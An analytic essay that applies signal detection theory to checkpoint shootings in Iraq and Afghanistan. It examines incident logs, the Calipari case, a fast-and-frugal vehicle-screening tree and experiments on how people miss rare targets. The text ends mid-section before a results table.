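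Insurgents made up about 14 percent of the dead. This percentage does not measure how often soldiers who fired were firing at insurgents, because several people may die in one car and the soldiers who wrote the logs decided whom to call an insurgent. In Ramadi in June 2005, for example, Marines fired at the grille of an Opel that kept coming at 40 to 45 miles per hour, and then at the driver. They killed seven of the 11 civilians inside, two of them children. According to the log, so many people died because of the shots at the grille, which had probably travelled through the car at floor level, where the family had put the children.

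The logs contain errors too. After soldiers in Tal Afar killed a couple in January 2005, one of the soldiers recorded that the six children in the back seat were unharmed, but a bullet had pierced an 11-year-old boy's spine and paralysed him, as Channel 4 News reported. Another log describes a laser, a spotlight, shouts and warning shots before a patrol killed a driver who was reversing away. His two passengers later told the Bureau's researchers that there had been no warning and that the soldiers had rammed their car.

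### What changed in 2006

Lieutenant General Pete Chiarelli, the second-highest-ranking US general in Iraq, began a campaign in early 2006 to reduce these shootings, which he believed were creating new insurgents. His staff started by counting them. According to Stars and Stripes, the first eight weeks of data showed about 10 incidents a day, including those in which nobody fired. About 5 percent killed an Iraqi civilian and 11 percent injured one.

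Chiarelli insisted he was not changing the rules of engagement. He wanted soldiers to count the people in a car, because few if any suicide car bombers had brought passengers, and his staff tested lasers that might get a driver's attention sooner than a hand wave. One brigade commander asked for kits of cones, signs and spike mats to block the road well ahead of a convoy. Officials also made training videos to explain that an apparent suicide bomber might be a distracted mother with a car full of children, and they planned a media campaign to teach Iraqis how to behave near convoys. In signal detection terms, most of these measures would give soldiers better evidence without changing their threshold for shooting.

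Civilian deaths fell by roughly 70 percent, from almost 25 a month in 2005 to about seven a month from May 2006 to the end of 2009. The Bureau's figures, as Truthout gives them, are 22 killed in 2004, nearly 300 in 2005, and 320 in the later period. The low figure for 2004 is hard to believe, given what Human Rights Watch found in one city in 2003, and may reflect poor recording. Officials told Stars and Stripes that nobody had tracked such incidents reliably before 2006.

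It is uncertain how much of the fall was due to Chiarelli. In July 2005, well before his campaign, a senior US official claimed that escalation-of-force incidents had halved in four months. He gave no figures, and the Los Angeles Times' *Shots to the Heart of Iraq* reported his claim alongside a Baghdad police count of 33 unarmed civilians killed and 45 injured by US forces in the ten weeks to 12 July. Bagwell attributes a dramatic fall in casualties to the new use of the escalation steps in 2005. The amount of fighting and the number of US patrols also changed over the following years. To separate these causes, analysts would need to know how many vehicles soldiers encountered each month, which nobody recorded.

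### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

The best-documented case took place on 4 March 2005, when US soldiers at a roadblock near Baghdad airport fired on a Toyota Corolla carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. Nicola Calipari, the Italian intelligence officer who had negotiated her release, died shielding her with his body. The gunfire also wounded Sgrena and the officer driving the car. The US and Italian governments investigated and published separate reports.

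Since 15 February, the soldiers' usual job had been to patrol the airport road and look for bombs. According to the US Army report, as copied on the blog Grillotalpa (2005), their captain received two radio alerts about possible car bombs during the patrol, one for a black car and one for a white car, and his lieutenant passed them on to the troops. Descriptions this vague fit many harmless cars, but they can still make soldiers more ready to fire.

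That evening the unit was running a "blocking position", where soldiers turn cars away without searching them. Human Rights Watch (2005) notes that the unit's written procedures for checkpoints gave no guidance on blocking positions. Army investigators also found no evidence that the soldiers had trained for them before reaching Iraq.

The soldiers had two devices for warning drivers before they fired, a spotlight and a laser pointer. By the Army's account, the gunner had his spotlight on the car by the time it reached an "alert line" on the road. A critical blogger, jukeboxgrad, used distances from the Army report to calculate that the car came into view only 21 metres before the line. At 50 miles per hour, roughly the speed the Army alleged, it would have covered that distance in 0.94 seconds. In that time the gunner would have had to notice the car, lift the spotlight, switch it on and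 aim it with one hand.

The arithmetic is correct, and even at half the speed, the gunner would have had less than two seconds. The driver had no more time than the gunner did. A car travelling at 50 miles per hour needs more than 50 metres to stop, so a driver who braked the instant the light appeared would still have gone well past the line.

The two governments disagreed about almost every cue a classifier would have used. The soldiers said that the car was speeding and that the driver ignored repeated warnings, including shots in the air, but the driver and Sgrena disputed this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Clears Troops in Italian's Death*. The Irish Times' *Italian report on Baghdad killing rejects US findings* reported that the Italian investigators denied that the car had approached at high speed. The Washington Times (2005) quoted them as also calling its speed "irrelevant".

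They could not prove their version either. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Baghdad shooting highlights checkpoint shortcomings* reports their complaint that US officials had not preserved the scene, so nobody could reconstruct the car's speed, its stopping distance or the positions of the vehicles.

The Italians and Americans also disagreed about what the Americans knew. The Italians maintained that US authorities were "indisputably" aware that the two agents were in Baghdad, though probably not of the details of their mission. The US investigators thought that coordination beforehand could have prevented the shooting. A phone call would have given the soldiers better evidence than anything they could see from the roadblock.

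The US and Italy both accepted that the killing was unintentional. The US command called it a "tragic accident" and disciplined no one, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. The Italians blamed stress and inexperience, and noted that no signs had warned drivers of the roadblock. The Americans partly agreed about the signs, since their investigators recommended a review of warning signs and of how soldiers set up blocking positions, a reporter told PBS.

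### Afghan reports and the reliance on one cue

Keller and Katsikopoulos analysed leaked reports of vehicles that approached NATO forces in Afghanistan between January 2004 and December 2009. Two raters coded 1,087 reports independently, agreed on 86 percent at first, and discarded 27 that they could not settle. Of the remaining 1,060 vehicles, 1,053 were harmless. Soldiers killed or injured 204 civilians in these encounters. The other seven vehicles were used in successful suicide attacks.

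| Highest level of force used against a harmless vehicle | Incidents | Civilians killed or injured | Casualties per 100 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon shown, or flare or laser used | 124 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Warning shot | 733 | 33 | 4.5 |
| Disabling shot | 103 | 34 | 33 |
| Lethal shots | 93 | 135 | 145 |
| Total | 1,053 | 204 | 19 |

The 19 percent of these incidents in which soldiers went beyond warning shots produced 83 percent of the casualties. The last rate exceeds 100 because many cars carried several people. Warning shots account for about one casualty in six.

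Every report of a harmless vehicle includes one cue, whether the driver complied by slowing down, stopping or moving out of the way. Soldiers stopped escalating every time a driver complied. When a driver did not comply, they raised the level of force in 1,020 incidents, repeated the same level in 29 and gave up in four.

Keller and Katsikopoulos see good reasons for this. A soldier guarding a bomb disposal team has to keep traffic away no matter who is driving, and a slower car gives him more time to think. Soldiers may also believe that civilians will stop and bombers won't. Only the last reason depends on failure to stop being evidence of a threat, so some soldiers may have fired warning shots at drivers they thought were probably innocent.

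The reports on the seven attacks describe the damage but no warnings, levels of force or suspicious behaviour. Keller and Katsikopoulos conclude that relying on compliance does not stop an attack that is already under way. The evidence for this is weak, because the attackers may have ignored every signal, obeyed them in order to get close, or arrived before anyone could signal. The files also cannot show how many attackers saw the soldiers and turned back.

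The reports also leave out drivers who stopped at once, because soldiers wrote a report only if they went beyond the first shout or wave. Seven attacks in 1,060 reports is about 0.7 percent, but the share of attackers among all the vehicles that soldiers signalled to must have been lower, perhaps much lower.

New directives from NATO commanders to protect civilians had little effect on these decisions. Keller and Katsikopoulos cite United Nations figures for the years that followed. Civilian deaths from close air support, which higher levels of command had to approve, fell from 359 in 2009 to 187 in 2011. Where individual soldiers had to judge a threat under time pressure, there were 36 civilian deaths in 2009, 45 in 2010 and 38 in 2011.

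### What ignoring a warning proves

How suspicious is a driver who keeps coming? The answer depends on how often harmless drivers do the same. Keller, Czienskowski and Feufel (2014), in *Tying up loose ends*, estimated this for each type of warning while designing a decision aid for checkpoints. They also assumed that suicide attackers never comply, so that an attacker keeps coming unless a flare or bullet hits him. Dividing the attackers' rate by the harmless drivers' rate gives the likelihood ratio of ignoring each warning. The last column below starts from a base rate of 0.1 percent, as on the quiet road in the earlier example, and treats the warnings as independent:

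| Warning ignored | Harmless drivers who keep coming | Attackers who keep coming | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attacker so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving | 50% | 100% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Shouting | 50% | 100% | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flare or dazzling laser | 60% | 99% | 1.65 | 0.7% |
| Warning shot | 8% | 97% | 12 | 7.4% |

The product of the four ratios is about 80. This raises the odds of an attack from 1:999 to about 80:999, so the driver is still about 93 percent likely to be harmless.

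If 100 of 100,000 vehicles carry attackers, 99,900 are harmless. Waving stops half of the harmless vehicles and shouting stops half of the rest, which leaves 24,975. Flares reduce that number to 14,985, and warning shots reduce it to about 1,200. About 96 of the vehicles carrying attackers are also still coming. Soldiers who then shot to kill would fire on 12 or 13 harmless vehicles for every one carrying attackers. The flares and warning shots would already have killed or injured someone in about 700 harmless vehicles.

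The warning shot provides most of the evidence about whether a driver is an attacker, but it is also the most dangerous warning. If a driver ignores waving, shouting and a flare, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of less than seven, so a soldier who has tried all three still knows very little. The military experts whom Keller and colleagues interviewed thought there was time for at most four actions, and only two if the vehicle was approaching at high speed. If those two are a shout and a warning shot, a driver who ignores both has a 2.4 percent probability of being an attacker.

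On the busy road in the earlier example, where the base rate is 10 percent, a driver who ignores all four warnings is about 90 percent likely to be an attacker. Soldiers who learned there to treat such drivers as attackers would be wrong far more often on the quiet road.

These figures are rough. Military experts estimated the rates for waving and shouting. The instructors who supplied the study's other estimates had served in Kosovo but not in Afghanistan. The rates for flares and warning shots come from the leaked Afghan reports, which have gaps. The assumption that attackers never comply overstates how incriminating it is to ignore a warning, since a patient bomber may slow down to get closer.

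It is also doubtful that drivers' responses to the warnings are independent. A driver who misses a wave because he is looking at his phone is likely to miss the shout as well. If exactly the same harmless drivers missed the wave, the shout and the flare, failing to respond to all three would be no stronger evidence of an attack than failing to respond to the wave alone. The probability that the driver is an attacker after the warning shot would then be a little over 2 percent.

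### When drivers cannot see or understand the signal

A warning can separate attackers from innocent drivers only if innocent drivers notice it, understand it and can do what it asks. If none of them can, innocent drivers and attackers alike keep approaching, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a driver's failure to stop is not evidence of an attack.

In September 2008, soldiers in a convoy in northern Iraq shouted, waved and showed their weapons to an elderly man driving a pickup truck towards them. He had cataracts and apparently could not see them. When they fired warning shots, he realised he was under fire and tried to stop, but his brakes were bad and he lost control of the truck. The soldiers then killed him. Truthout describes the case from the military's log. Each warning he failed to obey must have made the soldiers more suspicious, although his poor eyesight and bad brakes explained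 why he did not stop.

Other signals failed because they meant something different to the people who saw them, a cue shift that the army itself caused. US convoys sometimes held up a clenched fist to tell drivers to keep back, but the usual sign for "stop" in Iraq is a raised open hand, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in 2005. Chiarelli had similar doubts about shouting, because most of his soldiers spoke no Arabic.

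Harmless drivers at a dark roadblock may not recognise a warning shot, perhaps because their music is loud or they think bandits are shooting. If half of them fail to recognise it, instead of the 8 percent in the table, the likelihood ratio of ignoring the shot falls from 12 to about 2. A driver who has ignored all four warnings then has only a 1.3 percent probability of being an attacker, even if the other three warnings work as before, but he looks as dangerous to the soldier as he would in daylight.

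Bagwell's first two steps, attention and communication, address this problem, and he blames communication failures for many cases in which soldiers mistook civilians for threats. Signs in the local language, lights and barriers help because they reduce the share of innocent people who keep approaching. Failure to stop then becomes better evidence of a threat, which a stricter rule about when to shoot could not achieve.

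### Fear, stereotype and "hostile intent"

Missed signals do not explain every case. In *Dangerous feelings*, Gregory (2019) reviewed 154 declassified incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. Investigators had found that soldiers followed the rules of engagement in 119 incidents and broke them in only five. In one incident, soldiers shot a man wandering in the road after mistaking the potato in his hand for a grenade. In another, they pursued and shot a man because he had made a "suspicious U-turn" on his way to a checkpoint.

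Gregory argues that vague rules are only part of the explanation. Soldiers also relied on feelings and instincts, which he says were shaped by assumptions about race and gender before anyone arrived at the checkpoint. A man of military age was already suspect, so an ordinary action such as looking nervous or reaching into a pocket could count as hostile intent. The summary in Inkstick's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints More Dangerous* adds that soldiers wrote about bad feelings and gut instincts even when investigators asked only for facts, and that they were more likely to see such men as threats where there had been earlier attacks.

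The soldiers' statements are good evidence that feelings entered into their decisions, but weaker evidence of how many shootings stereotypes caused, because the reports cover encounters that went wrong and there is no matching set in which soldiers saw a young man, felt uneasy and let him pass. Suspicion after an earlier attack may be partly reasonable, since the base rate of attacks at that checkpoint may be higher. It becomes an error when it outlasts the danger or when soldiers treat every young man as though he shared the attackers' intentions.

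A finding that soldiers followed the rules doesn't show that their judgment was good. Bagwell explains that the standard is whether a reasonable soldier in similar circumstances would have seen a threat, so a fear or stereotype shared by most soldiers in a unit can pass as reasonable. The files also lean towards the soldiers' accounts. In one case listed in ACLU's *Documents received from the Department of the Army*, the investigating officer typed that a fatal shooting was within the rules, but a handwritten note on the same page says "Proper escalation of force not used." The file contained no statements from Iraqi witnesses.

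### The case for firing early

Soldiers had good reasons to be afraid. In a case reported by NPR (2006), a lone man in a white car, a match for the profile of a suicide bomber, drove towards a US position at 30 to 40 miles per hour. He was about 100 metres away, and one of the soldiers had about six seconds to decide whether to fire. Waiting for better evidence uses up that time, and a car bomb can kill a whole squad. Chiarelli himself praised a gunner near Fallujah who fired on an approaching vehicle in 2006. The vehicle was full of explosives, and he believed many people would have died if the soldiers had reacted differently.

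A private contractor who had seen a colleague die in a suicide bombing told the Los Angeles Times that he would "rather be tried by 12 than carried by six". He considered failing to shoot an attacker far worse than shooting someone harmless. A European diplomat told the newspaper that US forces put protecting their own troops first, while the British gave it less weight, and he thought this made the Americans more jumpy. If he was right, the two armies used different thresholds for firing in the same country because they weighed these errors differently.

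Even at the 7.4 percent probability of an attack from the warning calculation, the formula for the best threshold justifies lethal fire if a miss is more than about 12.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who expects the bomb to kill 15 people might accept that ratio. But the shots may also kill several people, as they did in Ramadi, and they may not stop the bomb. If only a shout and a warning shot have come first, the required ratio is about 41, and it is higher still if drivers can't understand the signals.

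In the Iraq logs, 681 civilians and 13 coalition soldiers died in these incidents, or about 52 civilians for every soldier. Critics can read this as proof that soldiers fired far too readily, and soldiers can reply that so few of them died because they fired early. Deciding between these readings would require a count of the attacks that early fire prevented or deterred, which the logs do not provide. Gregory quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, as saying of the shootings there, "We have shot an amazing number of people", and adding that none had proved to be a real threat.

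More distance would help whichever side is right, because it gives soldiers time to use better warnings and drivers time to obey them. If a car is approaching at 40 miles per hour, moving the first sign 100 metres farther from the checkpoint gives both more than five extra seconds, nearly as long as the soldier in the NPR case had in total.

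## A vehicle-screening rule tested on the Afghan reports

Soldiers in Afghanistan relied heavily on whether drivers complied, and Bagwell's threat assessment process gave them other cues but no way to combine them. Keller and Katsikopoulos wrote a rule that combines three cues and tested it on the leaked reports. Because the rule is explicit, anyone can work out how it would have classified most of the recorded vehicles, which isn't possible with a soldier's judgment.

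### Three questions in a fixed order

The rule is a fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. In *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011) define such a tree as having one exit, an answer that ends the decision, at every question except the last, which has two. Paramedics use one to sort casualties after a disaster. They first ask whether an injured person can walk. If so, treatment can wait, and they ask nothing else.

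At a checkpoint, the soldier first checks whether the vehicle has more than one occupant. If it does, he classes it as harmless. If the driver is alone and doesn't comply with the signals, the soldier classes him as hostile. If a lone driver does comply, the soldier checks for any other sign of a threat, such as a car that matches an intelligence report, because a bomber may obey the signals to get close.

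Keller and Katsikopoulos built the tree from military literature and interviews with German instructors and combat veterans, before they had the Afghan reports. All the interviewees considered several occupants a good sign that a vehicle was civilian, because insurgents would not waste two suicide attackers on one car. They did not think driving alone should count as hostile by itself, since many harmless people do it.

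The reports alone could not have produced a usable rule. Fitting a statistical model requires examples of both threats and harmless cases. The seven attack reports recorded only one of the tree's cues, the number of occupants, and it was always one, so a model fitted to these data would have classed every lone driver as a bomber.

Simple trees also perform well with small samples. In a comparison across 30 data sets that Keller and Katsikopoulos cite, the best complex model was right in 82 percent of cases and the best simple one in 78 percent when both were trained on most of the data. With the smallest training samples, the best complex model scored 76 percent and the best simple one 75 percent. But the training and test cases came from the same data sets, so the comparison does not show how well a simple tree performs when moved to a new setting.

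### How the exits set the threshold

Luan and colleagues prove that choosing a tree's exits has the same effect as setting a threshold, though the tree has no visible one. If two trees have the same questions in the same order but different exits, then at the first question where the exits differ, one tree flags everyone who gives the suspicious answer, and the other clears everyone who gives the innocent answer and continues with the rest. Anyone the second tree flags later must have given the suspicious answer at this question, so the first tree flags that person too. This is true of both threats and harmless cases, so whatever the later exits are, the first tree's hit rate and false alarm rate are both at least as high, just as they would be with a lower threshold.

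A tree with three questions can have four patterns of exits. The checkpoint tree clears vehicles at the first question and flags them at the second, which makes it the second strictest of the four. If soldiers reversed the first exit and classed every lone driver as hostile, the tree would flag at least 163 of the 1,053 harmless vehicles in the Afghan reports, instead of 78. Commanders can therefore adjust a tree to a new base rate or cost ratio without finding new cues, but only in large steps.

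### The test on the Afghan reports

Keller and Katsikopoulos sorted the harmless vehicles by the answers to the three questions:

| Type of harmless vehicle | Vehicles | Flagged by the tree | People soldiers killed or injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several occupants | 890 | 0 | 183 |
| Lone driver who did not comply | 74 | 74 | 10 |
| Lone driver who complied, no other sign of threat | 85 | 0 | 8 |
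| Lone driver who complied, other sign of threat | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 1,053 | 78 | 204 |

They conclude that the tree would have cut civilian casualties from 204 to 78, a reduction of more than 60 percent. The whole gain comes from vehicles that the tree clears, nearly all of which had several occupants. For lone drivers who did not comply, they expect the tree to result in 74 casualties, compared with 10 under the soldiers' decisions.

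The two totals measure different things, because 204 is the number of people hurt and 78 is the number of vehicles flagged. Science News' *Decision tree for soldiers could reduce civilian deaths* treats the 78 as potential casualties, which would be right only if soldiers hurt every flagged driver and nobody else. But soldiers would still have to stop the 975 vehicles that the tree clears. Keller and Katsikopoulos see little reason to go beyond a warning shot with these, but incidents that ended with a warning shot had about 4.5 casualties per 100. At that rate, warning shots at all 975 vehicles would hurt about 44 people. If soldiers also hurt all 78 flagged drivers, the total would be 122, a reduction of 40 percent. If they hurt only the 13 people who were actually hurt in the flagged vehicles, the total would be 57, a reduction of 72 percent.

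Counting vehicles for both the soldiers and the tree gives a fairer comparison. Soldiers fired disabling or lethal shots at 196 harmless vehicles and the tree flags 78, which happens to be 60 percent fewer. The claimed reduction is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many fewer harmless vehicles soldiers would treat as hostile, but not a reasonable forecast of casualties.

Even this estimate depends on when the soldier asks the second question. Drivers who stopped at the first shout or wave are missing from the reports, so the 89 lone drivers counted as compliant probably obeyed a later warning. A soldier who judged compliance right after the first shout might have flagged all 163 lone drivers, only 17 percent fewer than the 196 vehicles soldiers fired at.

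The reports also can't show how many attackers the tree would have caught. All seven apparently drove alone, so the first question would not have cleared them, but nobody knows whether the other two would have. The tree's hit rate on these attacks could therefore be anything from zero to 100 percent. Keller and Katsikopoulos think it would probably have made soldiers safer, which is plausible if the attackers rushed at their targets. But without a hit rate, the fall in false alarms does not show that the tree is the better rule.

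Seven attacks are also too few to show that attackers drive alone. If a third of attackers brought passengers, there would still be about a 6 percent chance that all seven came alone.

### What soldiers do after a flag

Keller and colleagues had already simulated a related tree in 2014, with speed instead of compliance as the second question. They combined it with sequences of up to four warnings or shots in order of increasing force, from waving to lethal fire. This gave 187,571 variants, which they ran on about 200,000 simulated vehicles. They counted a hit when soldiers killed or injured an attacker, and a false alarm when soldiers killed or injured someone in a harmless vehicle. The 12 best variants had a hit rate of about 0.8 and a false alarm rate of about 0.02.

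Better classification could not have raised the hit rate much further. By the study's estimates, a disabling shot kills or injures the attacker 29 percent of the time, and a lethal shot does so in 72 percent of the remaining cases, for a total of 80 percent. Keller and colleagues found that the choice of actions affected the results so much that it arguably often matters more than the choice of classification model type.

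The researchers narrowed the 12 variants down to one simple rule. For a car with several occupants, soldiers wave, shout, fire a warning shot and then a disabling shot. For a slow lone driver, they wave or shout, then fire warning, disabling and lethal shots in turn. For a fast lone driver, they start with a disabling shot and follow it with a lethal one. They stop escalating at any stage if the driver complies.

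The study's figures also imply that nearly 60 percent of the harmless vehicles with casualties have several occupants, although the tree correctly classes all of them as harmless. These cars are so common that even a small risk from each warning or disabling shot adds up. Ending the sequence at the warning shot would prevent about a quarter of false alarms, but about 2 percent of cars with several occupants would then drive through, compared with about 0.1 percent under the full sequence.

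The simulation assumes that soldiers can immediately and correctly see a vehicle's speed and number of occupants. Keller and Katsikopoulos note that soldiers might need telescopic sights or infrared equipment to count the occupants. A cue that works in daylight may therefore be unavailable at night.

Keller told Science News that if the tree were a drug, it would be time for a clinical trial. *Training Fast and Frugal Heuristics in Military Decision Making* (Banks, Gamblin and Hutchinson, 2020) reports a trial of a different tree with 58 British Army officer cadets and junior officers. Some spent about two hours learning the tree, which uses three cues to decide whether to attack, defend, withdraw or call for outside firepower. Their decisions on written scenarios were about as accurate as those of officers using the army's standard method, and they found the task less mentally demanding.

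The trial measured accuracy as agreement with six expert instructors, whose answers had also supplied the rule. It is good evidence that soldiers can learn a tree quickly, but not that the tree gives the right answer in combat. Banks and colleagues caution that their rule suits only the kind of situation they built it for, and that other situations would need other trees.

### Estimates from Kosovo

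The simulated vehicles in the 2014 study came from interviews with German instructors. Keller and colleagues asked them how common each type of vehicle was and how many of each type would be suicide attackers. The instructors, who knew only Kosovo at first hand, had to rely on second-hand information about attacks. They estimated that 80 percent of vehicles had several occupants and that none of these carried attackers. Their estimates for lone drivers were:

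| Lone driver | Share of all vehicles | Attackers within this group | Attackers as a share of all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, no other sign of threat | 14.4% | 0.7% | 0.10% |
| Slow, other sign of threat | 3.6% | 25% | 0.90% |
| Fast, no other sign of threat | 1.6% | 50% | 0.80% |
| Fast, other sign of threat | 0.4% | 75% | 0.30% |
| Total | 20% | 10.5% | 2.10% |

The last column adds up to a base rate of 2.1 percent. At that rate, a checkpoint handling 500 vehicles a day would meet about ten suicide bombers daily, which is hard to believe. In the Afghan reports, attackers made up 0.66 percent of the vehicles, and even that is probably an overestimate. Keller and colleagues thought the instructors' estimates were unlikely to be accurate. The estimate for cars with several occupants was much closer to the reports, where such cars made up about 85 percent of the harmless vehicles.

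After a pure prior shift, the rule would keep its hit rate of about 81 percent and its false alarm rate of about 1.9 percent, with these results:

| Base rate | Attackers killed or injured per 10,000 vehicles | Harmless vehicles with casualties | Harmless vehicles per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% (instructors' estimates) | 170 | 186 | 1.1 |
| 0.66% (Afghan reports) | 53 | 189 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% (the quiet road) | 8 | 190 | 23 |

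Keller and colleagues chose among the variants by highest hit rate, then lowest false alarm rate, then fewest vehicles driving through. These measures barely depend on the base rate, so the same variants would have been chosen if attackers had been 20 times rarer. Under the formula for the best threshold, however, rarer attackers would require a stricter rule unless the cost ratio had also risen.

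Soldiers fire without warning at fast lone drivers. By the instructors' estimates, 55 percent of these drivers are attackers. Correcting for the base rate in the Afghan reports lowers this to 27 percent. On the quiet road it would be 5.4 percent, so soldiers there would fire at 17 or 18 harmless drivers for every attacker.

A cue shift could lower the probability further. The instructors' figures imply that about 5 percent of harmless lone drivers approach fast. If 20 percent did so on the quiet road, perhaps because it was straight and empty, the probability that a fast lone driver was an attacker would be about 1.4 percent.

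### Children in the back seat

Keller and colleagues put the number of occupants first partly because their sources indicated that cars with several occupants had never been involved in a suicide attack. That may have been true of Afghanistan, but Iraq had an apparent counterexample as early as April 2003. A car approached a checkpoint near the Haditha Dam, and a pregnant woman got out and screamed in fear. When soldiers went towards the car, it exploded, killing the woman, the driver and three of the soldiers, according to PBS (2003). A US general said it was impossible to know whether she had taken part willingly. CBS News' *Suicide Bombers Kill 3 Coalition Soldiers* relays an Iraqi report, apparently about the same explosion, that two women had carried out the attack.

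In March 2007, Major General Michael Barbero described a more deliberate deception to reporters at the Pentagon. Soldiers had stopped a car at a checkpoint in Baghdad. "Children in the back seat lower suspicion. We let it move through," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bombers are said to use young decoys*. He said the adults then parked the car, ran away and detonated a bomb with the two children still inside. The attack also killed three bystanders near a market.

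It is uncertain whether this happened as the general described. In CBS News' *Iraqi Police*, two policemen said he was referring to a bombing in the Shaab district that killed eight people. A shop owner there told police that he and other residents had refused to let a man park until they saw the children. The police accounts did not establish whether the children were among the victims. A US spokesman in Baghdad repeated the general's version, but Mail & Guardian's *Iraqi insurgents blow up car with children inside* (2007) reported that commanders were still investigating. CNN's Baghdad correspondent, Michael Ware, doubted that anyone could yet say whether it had happened at all.

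If Barbero's account is right, the tree's strongest cue failed because the checkpoint had a different purpose from the one the tree was designed for. Insurgents may not want to waste two suicide attackers on one car, but these adults planned to escape, and the children were not attackers. Keller and Katsikopoulos designed the tree to protect soldiers from a bomber driving at them, but this car was apparently no danger to the soldiers at the checkpoint, because the bombers' target was a market on the other side.

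Keller and Katsikopoulos foresaw that insurgents might put two attackers in a car, and said soldiers could adapt the tree to the new data. Changing the tree is easy, but the data could take years to arrive. If half of all attackers started bringing passengers, an army would have to suffer five attacks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one with a passenger. If only one attacker in ten did so, it would take 29. The Afghan reports contain seven attacks in six years. At that rate, five attacks would take more than four years and 29 would take about 25.

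Intelligence, failed attacks and reports from other wars could shorten the wait if someone records who was in each car. Each of the seven Afghan reports mentions only one hostile person killed, a count that might leave out a child or a hostage in the back seat. A first attack with passengers would show that the cue can fail, but not how often.

If commanders dropped the first question as soon as they received a single report, soldiers would go back to judging families mainly by whether they complied, a practice that killed or injured 183 people in cars with several occupants. A report as doubtful as the one from Baghdad would be a poor reason to make that change. Even if half of all attackers brought passengers, a car with several occupants on the quiet road would have only about a one in 1,700 chance of carrying an attacker. Commanders could still treat passengers as a strong reason not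 to shoot, but no longer exempt cars with children from a search before they enter a market.

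## Experiments on people who judge threats, alone and with machine advice

Experimenters choose the base rate of attackers, so they can test how people behave when attackers are more common. Checkpoint records can't show this because nobody controlled how many attackers came. Experimenters also know the right answer in every case, so they can count misses as well as false alarms, and they can supply machine advice that they know to be wrong. However, participants are in no physical danger, and most of the experiments use still pictures.

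### Searching for rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets in a task modelled on baggage screening. The searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did, as Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) recount in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*. False alarms were negligible. Psychologists call the higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

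It looks like carelessness, but the best threshold does get stricter as threats get rarer. By the formula, the searchers in fact adjusted too little. The last two columns below show how many targets they would have missed if they had started from the same 7 percent and then moved their threshold as far as the formula requires:

| Images with a target | Targets missed | Misses by the formula if d′ = 3 | Misses by the formula if d′ = 2 |
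|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% | 35% |
| 1% | 30% | 52% | 79% |

The searchers moved their threshold only about 40 to 65 percent of the way. This holds for any cost ratio they had in mind, as long as they kept it constant, because a constant ratio cancels out of the comparison. An airport manager alarmed by a 30 percent miss rate thinks missing a bomb is far worse than these searchers thought missing a picture was.

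Some of the misses may have had causes other than the threshold, in which case the threshold moved even less. Fleck and Mitroff let searchers correct their previous answer, and found that many had noticed the rare target but answered "nothing there" too quickly, out of habit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that people disengage from the task when targets are rare. If that were the main cause, d′ should fall as well, because someone who isn't paying attention misses targets without avoiding many false alarms.

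Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare had no consistent effect on d′ but made the threshold much stricter. The average person searching for rare targets was stricter than roughly 96 percent of people searching for common ones. The true shift in threshold may be smaller, because small studies reported the biggest shifts and more than half of the qualifying comparisons lacked usable data.

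Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped test cases into routine breast cancer screening. Specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers there, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where cancers were common.

How often each kind of target appears also matters, so a guard who sees plenty of knives may still miss an unusual bomb. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players of a baggage-screening game looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these rare items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time.

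Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only one helped people find rare targets, which was to add bursts to the session in which targets were common and people got feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also increased false alarms, as a more lenient threshold would.

### When threats become scarce, the idea of a threat can widen

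Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when people judged computer-generated faces, they began to see neutral faces as threatening as threatening faces became rare. Warning people about the effect did not stop it, and neither did paying them to resist it.

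In Undark's *Why Our Brains Constantly Create New Threats*, Levari compares this to people watching for crime who start to call jaywalking suspicious once serious crime becomes rare. In signal detection terms, their threshold becomes more lenient when, according to the formula, it should become stricter.

Feedback explains much of the difference between these results and Wolfe's. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested both effects in simple classification tasks. As targets became rare, people became stricter if they received feedback on their answers and more lenient if they didn't. One explanation is that people who are repeatedly told that nothing was there learn that targets are rare. Without feedback, someone who has answered "no" 50 times in a row may begin to doubt that they would recognise a target.

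The widening seems to be weaker in more realistic tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Song and Wolfe in which people watched for road hazards. When hazards were rare, people became stricter about what they called a hazard only if they received feedback. Without feedback, they showed no clear shift towards leniency. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) tested experts and novices on distinguishing cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Both groups became stricter with feedback, and neither shifted significantly without it. So people reliably do not become stricter without feedback, but whether they become more lenient depends on the task.

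### Moving searchers without telling them

Madhavan and colleagues came closest to testing a change of deployment context. They trained students to find improvised weapons, such as sharp glass and metal tools, in X-ray images of bags. Depending on the group, 100, 50 or 20 percent of the training bags contained a weapon. Everyone then searched 100 more bags, of which 20 percent contained a weapon, but nobody told them about the base rate in either phase. The table gives hit rates and false alarm rates after the move:

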